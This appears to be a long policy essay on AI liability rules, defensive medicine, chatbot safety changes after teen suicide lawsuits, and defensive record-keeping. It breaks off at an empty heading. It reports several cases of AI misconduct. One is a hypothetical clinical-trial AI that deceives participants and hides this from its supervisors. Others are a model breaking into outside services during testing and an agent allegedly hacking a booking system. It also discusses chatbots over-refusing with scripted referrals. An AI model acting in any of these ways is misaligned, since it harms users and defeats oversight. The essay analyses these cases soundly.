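The law professor Gabriel Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for AI. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that courts ask narrow questions about negligence. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, not whether they should have built the system at all.

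The economic model supports part of this argument. A developer that adopts the comprehensive regime spends $200 million per release and still leaves a 0.1% risk of a $200 billion harm, which adds $200 million in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it will release any model that earns more than $200 million, even though each release costs society $400 million. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the harm in full would release only models worth more than $400 million to it.

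Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as careless in itself. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case which held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that released a model without being able to predict its behaviour. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence. Developers had instead said that they took reasonable precautions. These AI cases are few and recent, so they are weak evidence of how courts will treat a model that fails despite every known safeguard.

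His main objection to strict liability is that developers can't charge for all the benefits their models provide. A developer might publish a model that helps thousands of organisations find flaws in their software but also helps a few criminals attack them. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without rewarding it for the defence, so it might keep a useful model to itself. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should subsidise such benefits directly rather than let developers impose risks on others. That would work only if the subsidies went to the right models, and Weil accepts that people can reasonably dispute whether existing subsidies are well targeted.

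The two professors are closer on proof. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, a developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any firm that modified the model had intended or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let a jury infer carelessness from a sufficiently serious malfunction, or make the developer prove that it had been careful. Under both professors' proposals, a victim wouldn't have to identify the precaution the developer had missed. Under Ramakrishnan's, a developer could escape liability by proving reasonable care, which gives a firm facing ruin a reason to be careful. He argues that the company's chief lawyer could then tell executives that better testing might save the firm. The lawyer can't make that argument if the firm will be liable whatever it does.

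American courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they probably won't if they consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants courts to treat advanced models like dynamite, which can injure people however careful the blaster is. He wrote after an OpenAI model broke into several outside services during testing. But he acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for risks of physical harm, not stolen data or financial loss.

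Some scholars would base the liability rule on the type of harm. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects liability without fault for AI financial advisers, for example, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and neither the adviser nor an insurer can control it.

### Charging developers for near misses

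All these rules leave a gap for harms that no developer could pay for. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would fill it with safety regulation, which can require precautions regardless of a firm's assets. Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write the safety rules. He would instead make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

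In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each injured participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

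These payments deter enough only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The $2 billion award makes up for a $1 trillion harm if developers pay it about 500 times per catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $100 billion. Weil recognises this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?* and says prior approval, like that for new drugs, might be needed if near misses prove rare.

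Weil's plan also depends on near misses leading to lawsuits. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. This could reveal a serious danger, but few people would sue over a missed class. Even if the removed customer sued, punitive damages that reflected the danger would be an enormous multiple of the loss. American courts are reluctant to approve high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, so the plan would need either bolder judges or new legislation. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, and that juries would at least have seen how the system failed.

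A more serious objection is that developers could eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. They might train a model to stop cheating in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this possibility. He would award the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also do most to reduce the large risk. But how much preventing one reduces the other is one of the hardest things for a court to measure.

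### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other leading developers would pay any damages a bankrupt developer couldn't. Each would pay according to its riskiness, perhaps estimated from its computing power and AI revenue. The idea comes from the funds through which insurers in American states cover the debts of a failed competitor. The scheme would give developers a reason to monitor each other, share safety techniques and perhaps form a joint insurance fund.

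The developer that causes the catastrophe would still lose no more than its own assets, so any improvement has to come from its rivals. Suppose there are five developers like the one in Ramakrishnan's example, each with $5 billion. Together they could lose $25 billion if one of them caused a $200 billion catastrophe. The advanced regime would be the cheapest for the group, costing $175 million in precautions and expected damages, compared with $260 million for the basic regime and $225 million for the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime would become the cheapest only if there were eight such developers, with $40 billion between them. The developers would also need some way to inspect a rival's safety work and make the rival improve it.

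Another difficulty is that the proposed measure of riskiness depends on computing power and revenue, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would still pay the same share of the bill. Friedman leaves much of the design to a longer paper and does not claim that the scheme would be enough on its own.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make the largest developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure, even if the model had acted on its own. The harm could accumulate over a year. If a general model inside the triage tool caused 100 deaths across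 many hospitals in a year, the model's developer would be liable, while the hospitals would face only claims allowed by existing law.

If several large developers had helped create a model, the bill would let victims recover the full sum from any one of them. Developers that published their models for others to run would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also cancel contracts that made customers pay a developer's liabilities under it.

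For harms of a few billion dollars, this comes close to the standard model, since the largest developers could pay. For much larger harms it doesn't, because there is a limit to what a firm can lose. The bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or capital, and they could no longer avoid ruin by proving they took reasonable care. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when they can't get the evidence inside a developer's laboratories. That is a good reason to help victims get compensation, but doing so doesn't raise the limit on what a developer can lose.

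The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, takes the opposite approach. It would protect developers from liability for catastrophes that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol, followed it and released a report on their tests. Because the bill would not set a maximum level of risk, a developer in the economic model would choose the cheapest protocol that qualified.

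### Insurance

A developer with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the developer with $5 billion bought cover for a $200 billion harm, 97.5% of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance, and to require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. To release a model, a developer would have to either persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough or raise the capital to cover the risk itself.

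Suppose the law required full cover and insurers charged exactly the expected loss. If insurers could check the developer's precautions, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, at a total cost of $400 million including the premium. A requirement to have $40 billion in assets and insurance combined would lead to the same choice, so full cover might not be necessary.

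If insurers couldn't check the precautions, the premium would not depend on them. A fully insured developer would then gain nothing from care and, in Shavell's model, would take none. The risk of catastrophe would be 2%, compared with 1% if the developer had no insurance. Shavell therefore finds that requiring firms to hold minimum assets may work better in this case. Such a rule would also exclude some smaller firms whose work was worth the risk.

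Weil accepts that insurers need better ways to measure how dangerous a model is. He also expects that the damages for a catastrophe that killed a million people would exceed any plausible insurance policy.

### Can reputation do more than damages?

Ramakrishnan quotes a book on class actions that says several studies found that the reputational harm of a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they lose in court. This would strengthen the case for negligence over strict liability, because victims must find out what the company knew and which precautions it rejected to win a negligence claim, and the public may learn of it too. The prospect of such disclosure can also discourage a company from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan does not think publicity settles the choice of rule, because victims suing under strict liability would still look for evidence of misconduct to win larger damages.

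The book's claim rests on older research into corporate offenders, including a 1993 study of fraud, so it may not apply well to AI. Customers who learn that a company cheated them can leave, but the people harmed by an AI system are often not its customers. Concern for reputation probably adds most to a developer's care when the developer could easily afford the damages, since losing $500 million in sales might matter far more than paying $10 million in damages. It adds little when a catastrophe would already bankrupt the developer, because the owners would lose their investment anyway.

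## Has fear of lawsuits made medicine and chatbots safer, or only more cautious?

In Shavell's model, a firm pays for its own precautions, so it stops when further care would cost more than the harm it prevents. When a doctor orders a scan, the patient's insurer usually pays for it, but the doctor faces the lawsuit if a tumour is missed. Suppose a $500 scan lowers the chance of missing a tumour by 1 in 10,000, and a missed tumour does $1 million of harm. The scan prevents $100 of expected harm, so it wastes $400. But ordering it costs the doctor nothing and removes a small risk of a lawsuit.

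Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, the economist Daniel Kessler points to insurance to explain why liability fails to produce the right amount of care. Malpractice insurance pays most damages, which should make doctors less afraid of lawsuits, but it doesn't cover months of worry or a damaged reputation.

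### What doctors say they do

In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania. They chose the state because several malpractice insurers had just left and the others had raised their premiums sharply, according to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*. The doctors worked in six specialties that attract many lawsuits: emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedic surgery, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. Fox News' *Doctors' malpractice fears hurt health care* reported that 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% said they ordered tests, procedures or referrals they thought unnecessary.

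Extra tests mostly waste money, although some also carry risks. Studdert and colleagues were more worried about "avoidance behavior", in which doctors keep away from sources of legal risk. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) gives the example of doctors who avoid patients with complex medical problems. Those patients may need a specialist most, so a doctor's caution can leave the sickest people less safe. Pew also describes a second study, which found that the number of doctors grew more slowly between 1985 and 2001 in states that had not reformed their malpractice laws, though those states may have differed in other ways.

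We can't tell from the survey how much defensive medicine doctors practised. They described their own motives during a malpractice crisis, when those paying steep premiums had a reason to say that lawsuits distorted their work. A doctor who ordered one unnecessary scan a year could also truthfully report practising defensive medicine. And the survey did not follow patients, some of whom may have benefited from tests their doctors thought unnecessary.

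### Spending went up, but did patients do better?

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used records of all elderly patients on Medicare, a US public insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states reformed their malpractice laws during those years. Where the reforms directly reduced the pressure on doctors, for example by capping damages, medical spending fell by 5% to 9%, while deaths and complications did not change substantially.

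However, states choose whether to reform their laws, and those that did may also have been changing their health systems in other ways. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, avoided part of this problem by studying the US military health system. Active-duty service members can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract with the military. Retired members, and the dependants of those on active duty, can sue over treatment in either place.

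Frakes and Gruber used the other patients to subtract differences between military and civilian hospitals that were unrelated to immunity. Comparing only service members on and off base would mix those differences with the effect of immunity. The table shows the method with invented costs per stay.

| Patient | Civilian hospital | Military hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty member | $8,000, can sue | $7,440, can't sue | 7% less |
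| Dependant or retiree | $10,000, can sue | $9,800, can sue | 2% less |

In this example, military care is 2% cheaper even for people who can sue, so immunity accounts for only the other 5 percentage points. The real result is close to that. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less hospital care and 22% less diagnostic testing, based on records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. The researchers found a similar overall figure when they studied base hospital closures that sent service members to places where they could sue.

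If the threat of lawsuits protected patients, those without the right to sue should have fared worse. Frakes and Gruber found no sign of this in deaths over several periods or in hospital readmissions, but they call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so they may respond differently to legal risk. Service members are also healthier than most patients and few die in hospital. Neither deaths nor readmissions would capture harms such as long-lasting, avoidable pain.

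Five per cent is also much less than one might expect from a survey in which 93% of doctors admitted to practising defensive medicine. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the military researchers conclude that the practice exists but has a limited effect on American health spending.

Actual legal risk may matter less than doctors' beliefs about it. Insurance Journal's *Doctors' Fear of Lawsuits Trumps State Malpractice Tort Reforms* (2013) describes a study by the Center for Studying Health System Change, which found that Medicare patients had more diagnostic tests and emergency referrals if their doctors worried more about malpractice. This was true whether or not the state had adopted common malpractice reforms. The finding seems to conflict with Kessler and McClellan's result, although the two studies covered different kinds of care in different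 decades. Anxious doctors may also order more tests for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. But if fear is the cause, capping damages won't do much unless doctors notice the change and believe they are safer. Some hospitals have tried to reduce the fear more directly, through disclosure and apology programmes.

In 2020, Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care. Most of the studies found no link between greater liability and better outcomes for patients.

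These studies are good evidence that somewhat more liability raises spending, but not that it saves lives. They also don't show that doctors would be just as careful if nobody held them to account. A military doctor whose patients can't sue may still lose a post or a licence, and doctors in states with capped damages still faced lawsuits. Liability may also have improved medicine decades ago by establishing standards that doctors now follow out of habit, and studies of recent legal changes wouldn't detect that.

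### When the doctor and the AI disagree

AI gives clinicians a new reason to make defensive decisions, because it can leave a record that it flagged an abnormality they missed. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues presented mock jurors with lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had not detected it either.

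Suppose an AI tool flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and ten of those patients have cancer. If she trusts her own reading every time, ten patients have a strong case against her. If she orders a biopsy every time, she finds all ten cancers, and 990 people undergo a procedure they didn't need. Few of the 990 will sue, because an unnecessary biopsy seldom does enough harm for a lawyer to take the case. Finding one cancer for every 100 biopsies might justify the procedure, and finding one in 10,000 probably wouldn't, but ordering the biopsies lowers the radiologist's legal risk in both cases.

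If the tool marks a scan as clear and she has doubts, ordering another test is still the safest course legally. But if she is short of time, agreeing with the tool gives her some protection, since jurors judged a mistake less harshly when the tool had made it too. The Shenzhen hospital's rules on AI create a similar incentive, because a clinician who does the required check and then accepts a wrong recommendation is in a safer position than one who overrides a correct one.

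Deferring to the tool helps patients if the tool is right more often than the clinician when the two disagree. But if a triage nurse suspects that a heart drug is distorting the tool's result and is too afraid to override it, the hospital loses its only protection against a mistake the tool makes for every patient on that drug.

This is still a prediction about clinicians. The mock jurors' answers indicate what radiologists have reason to fear, and the military data suggest that doctors respond to such fears mainly by ordering tests. To find out whether fear of liability affects how clinicians use AI in the same way, researchers would need to compare how often clinicians override the same tool under different liability rules.

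### What the chatbot companies changed

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, minutes after talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Adam Raine was 16 when he died. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged his decline and suicide, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The dark side of AI*. Both companies then made several changes.

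| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-up directing users to a suicide lifeline; stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Parental controls and notices about time spent |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI | Default model updated to recognise and respond to distress |
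| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI | Adults can name a trusted person for ChatGPT to alert |
| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI | Short safety notes carry warning signs from one chat to the next |

Character.AI announced its October 2024 changes on the day the family sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It could hardly have built new filters in a day, so the work must have begun earlier. The company may have acted because it expected the lawsuit, or it may have been responding to the boy's death and chosen that day for the announcement.

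OpenAI also published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so immediately. It admitted that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. This is fairly direct evidence that the deaths, or the publicity about them, affected when OpenAI spoke, but weaker evidence about when it started work. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan but said that the work was already under way.

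Some safeguards were much older. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm and respond with sympathy. But long before the Raines sued, the company knew it could face lawsuits, partly because Garcia had already sued a competitor. Eleven days before the Raine suit, a critic in Psychiatric Times (2025) dismissed OpenAI's hiring of its first psychiatrist as a "self-serving attempt to limit legal liability". The critic offered no evidence of the company's motive beyond its past conduct.

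The most drastic change was Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for teenagers, announced in October 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster inferred from the timing that lawyers had prompted it. But in the year since the Garcia suit, other families had also sued, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and journalists had found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism noted that the company did not mention the lawsuits, an omission to be expected while it was still defending them. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

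### What the companies measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its October update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

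These figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. OpenAI's standard includes directing people to crisis lines, so a model could score better by mentioning them more often, even if this did not help users. In about a quarter of cases, the clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable.

The 2026 figures have the same limits. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses during long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, without giving the starting point. The rise could have been from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI did check for one downside of caution, and found that the safety notes made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in ordinary chats. However, excessive caution would do the most harm in other kinds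 of chats.

Character.AI's ban is even harder to assess. A teenager who loses access might sleep more and see friends, lie about their age and carry on, or move to an app with fewer safeguards. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step", but told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people emotionally dependent on its characters. In her view, the features that create this dependence remained in place for adults.

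### The case for less liability

Jain wants companies to face more legal pressure, but two writers who want them to face less share her worry about abrupt endings. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a student there, argue that chatbots help many people who would not otherwise seek help, and that lawsuits will lead companies to withdraw that help.

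Their argument starts with people who avoid professional care. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and some fear that a call to a crisis line will bring the police. Many will tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a person. In a survey of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another survey, 13% of respondents aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful.

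No company can prevent every suicide among its users. Miers and Yeh expect that if a company may be liable for any conversation later linked to a death, it will choose whatever looks safest in court. It could give out 988, the American crisis line, at the first mention of distress, or end the conversation. Either response can make a person feel ashamed or hopeless, especially someone who already knows about the crisis line and wanted something else. Suicide prevention training teaches people to build trust before they suggest where to find help. Miers and Yeh also fear that companies will stop investing in better ways to detect suicidal thoughts, since every attempt to help creates another conversation that a lawyer might use against them.

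This is like defensive medicine, except that the burden falls on a different party. An insurer pays for a doctor's unnecessary scan, while a chatbot's unhelpful reply leaves the user without help. The company may lose a little business if people leave, but it would lose far more from a lawsuit over a death. Turning away distressed users is also a form of avoidance, like a surgeon's refusal to take complicated cases, which was the more worrying kind of defensive medicine.

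The evidence that chatbots help is thin. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, which supports Miers and Yeh, concedes that the Replika data are a few years old and rely on users' own accounts. The survey may have missed people who stopped using Replika because it made them feel worse, and it couldn't include anyone who had died. Thirty people who say a chatbot kept them alive deserve attention, but without a comparison group, their answers can't show how many deaths chatbots prevent or cause overall.

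Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a shield like Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. According to Techdirt, a court had treated a service as more responsible for users' posts because it moderated them, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all before the law passed. Chatbots differ in an important way because the company's own system writes the words. Section 230 also mostly protects websites whether or not they moderate well, so a similar shield for chatbots would protect companies that never tried to help as well as those that tried and failed.

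So far, the largest companies have not behaved as Miers and Yeh predict. After the Raine suit, OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and trained ChatGPT to handle long conversations better. One reply that it published as an example to follow gives a frightened user the 988 number and then invites him to keep talking. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* accepts that new laws don't seem to have stopped OpenAI and Google from improving their models, though it warns that more litigation could change this. Character.AI, a smaller company with more to fear from each lawsuit, came closer to the prediction when it barred teenagers from conversations altogether.

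According to Miers and Yeh, a new California law requires chatbot companies to halt conversations about mental health unless they have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, such as directing users to crisis lines. A company that displays a crisis line number may therefore be obeying that law rather than guarding against a lawsuit. If courts also came to treat a referral as reasonable care, then under the economic model companies would provide one and have no legal reason to do more. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a better response if they knew of one.

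### Would the safeguards have come anyway?

Supporters of the lawsuits reply that chatbot companies had years to protect vulnerable users and did too little until families sued. *ChatGPT will see you now*, an article in the magazine Advocate written from the plaintiffs' side, argues that product-liability suits make it possible to act before another person gets hurt. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging among other things that it had made unfounded claims about safety and tested its models too little (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

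The timing gives this reply some support. Character.AI and OpenAI made most of their known changes after families sued, and OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for almost three years before it introduced parental controls. But the deaths, press coverage, regulators' inquiries and lawsuits came close together, and any of them could have prompted the changes. A company that cared only about its users would also have acted after learning that a teenager had died. Public blame, including the lawsuits, probably made the changes come sooner, but nobody has shown that the lawsuits had an effect of their own.

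Researchers could test whether the safeguards work without settling why the companies introduced them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations. A company could randomly give some of them an immediate referral and others a longer supportive conversation before the referral, using only replies that clinicians consider acceptable. Clinicians' disagreements over replies suggest that in many cases nobody knows which is better.

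Deaths would be the most important outcome and the hardest to study. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these users would die by suicide within a year, and the better reply would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and researchers would have to match users with death records while protecting their privacy. A survey of how users felt the next day could be much smaller. If 30% of one group and 27% of the other felt worse, about 3,600 people in each group would be enough. The survey would have to include people who stopped using the chatbot, because Miers and Yeh worry most about users driven away by a scripted reply.

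Frakes and Gruber could compare patients who had the right to sue with patients who didn't, but a similar comparison between American states may not work for chatbots. People in different states use much the same ChatGPT, so a liability shield in one state might change nothing there or change the product everywhere. Internal records would be more useful for finding out what lawsuits contributed. They could show when engineers proposed parental controls, who delayed or approved them, and whether the company's lawyers asked for scripted replies. The families' lawyers can demand such records in the California proceeding that now combines many of the cases against OpenAI, but a settlement like Character.AI's could keep them out of public view.

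## When does fear of blame produce paperwork instead of safety?

Employees who expect a court to read their records may write them with the court in mind. A risk assessment can help a manager decide whether to release a product, and it can also help defend that decision years later. Defensive documentation is record-keeping done mainly for the second purpose.

### Two assessments of one triage tool

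Suppose the firm that makes the triage tool learns that some heart drugs keep the pulse low during sepsis, and asks an employee to assess the risk. The table shows two documents she might write. The figures are invented for this example.

| | Detailed assessment | Vague assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Six weeks before release | Two days after release |
| Finding | Tool ranked 60 of 400 past sepsis patients on heart drugs as low priority (15%), against 4% of other sepsis patients | Firm considered common medicines and tested in line with industry practice |
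| What counts as failure | Ranking more than 5% of patients on heart drugs as low priority | Not stated; the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| What happens next | Head of clinical safety blocks use for these patients until the tool passes | Clinicians remain responsible for final decisions |

Everything in the vague assessment may be true, but it would not help a manager decide whether to release the tool. To tell the two kinds of record apart, an outsider can ask whether the document predates the decision, whether it could have stopped the release, and whether it states what would count as failure.

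A document's timing and its stated limit for failure don't conclusively show whether it was written to improve safety or to avoid blame. Nurses write honest notes after emergencies because they had no time before, and a firm can set a limit so generous that no product would ever reach it. One document can also serve both purposes. If a firm fixes its tool, a detailed assessment of the tool's faults is good evidence that the firm took reasonable care. But if the firm releases the tool unfixed and someone dies, the same assessment is strong evidence for the family, while a vague one would give their lawyer little to use. So a firm that isn't sure it will act on what it finds has a reason to prefer vagueness.

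### Defensive decisions

A defensive decision protects the person who makes it, even though another choice would better serve those at risk. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) reports that Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a public institution about such decisions. Managers in such studies typically report that between two and five of their ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive. Their main reasons were psychological, such as a wish to avoid conflict.

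Managers in the survey reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams communicated openly. People who can admit mistakes may have less need to protect themselves, but managers who feel secure for other reasons may also describe their teams more favourably. Either way, much of the fear seems to be of bosses and colleagues, so changing liability law might not reduce it.

Doing nothing is sometimes the safest choice for an official. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe officials who hold back from useful decisions because they fear a personal loss. A hospital manager could respond to the triage tool by commissioning repeated reviews. Nobody would blame her for a death that the tool might have prevented, and she would have the reviews as evidence of her caution.

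### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments on how having to explain a judgement changes it. They found that people thought harder and more self-critically only when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would face a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and sound reasoning and whose views they didn't know. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it. People who had already committed themselves when they learned they were accountable put their effort into justifying what they had done.

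The date on a risk assessment matters partly because an employee who writes it after the release, for a boss who has already approved the product, is in about the worst position to think honestly about the risks.

*Do the Right Thing* tested professionals rather than the usual laboratory volunteers. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Advertising is not safety-critical, but an engineer who reports to a product manager under a deadline faces a similar audience.

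*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews earlier research, which mostly favoured process accountability. But in a later forecasting contest, forecasters who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their method were better at sharing what they knew. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for method, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for accuracy.

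The contest could score people on outcomes because it was soon clear whether the events they forecast had happened. A hospital could do the same by counting each month how many septic patients the tool ranked as low priority. A developer can't wait for a catastrophe to test its safeguards, so outsiders have to judge it largely on process. They could still consider some results, such as how often hired testers get past the safeguards.

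In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors usually can't inspect an organisation's work itself, so they inspect the system that is supposed to control it, including policies, signatures and minutes. Organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. An auditor could confirm, for example, that all 200 nurses had signed a training form without discovering that the tool misranks patients on heart drugs. Power was interpreting why auditing spread, and his book doesn't show how often audits fail in this way.

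### Senior managers in British banks

Britain has tested personal accountability in banking since March 2016, when the Senior Managers Regime began making each senior manager of a bank responsible for a defined part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that part, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The test resembles negligence, since a manager who took such steps avoids the penalty even if the bank did serious harm.

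Managers cannot easily know in advance what counts as reasonable. Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, said it was neither possible nor helpful to list every case. The regulator expected managers to have good controls and processes and to create a culture in which misconduct was less likely. *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime*, by the banks' trade body UK Finance, noted managers' concern about what the standard meant in their daily work. This uncertainty probably encourages record-keeping, because a manager can file the minutes of a meeting about controls much more easily than she can prove that she built a healthy culture.

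The other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published its evaluation in December 2020. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2020), the PRA found that senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions and that firms and regulators could hold them to account more easily. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the PRA surveyed only 120 firms, under 10% of those covered. A bigger problem is that the firms were describing their own conduct to their own regulator and had good reason to say it had improved. The sample size matters less, because a random sample of 120 would estimate the figure to within about four percentage points.

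Few managers have been penalised. According to JD Supra, the PRA's fine against Hunter, a former bank chief executive, was only the third successful case against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules, and the second based on the reasonable-steps requirement. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) explains that the PRA sees the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and accepts that enforcement cases take a long time. Because punishment was so rare, any change in behaviour under the regime probably came from what managers feared and what supervisors asked them.

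Some of the new paperwork was useful. Every bank must keep a map of who is responsible for what, and UK Finance called these maps "immensely useful" because they exposed overlaps and gaps between managers. It objected only to having to notify the regulator of every change immediately. Another response seems more defensive. AFME, a European trade body for banks, reported that some firms had become reluctant to appoint people without directly relevant experience, because the manager who recruits them must be able to show reasonable steps. Hiring someone with that experience is easier to defend if things go wrong, even when another candidate would have done the job better.

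HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) explains that the government wanted to cut the burden of the regime without weakening its effect on standards. The surveys and complaints show that banks kept a lot of records and that many bankers thought behaviour had improved, but not what share of the effort went into records or whether banks took fewer dangerous risks.

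### What California made enforceable

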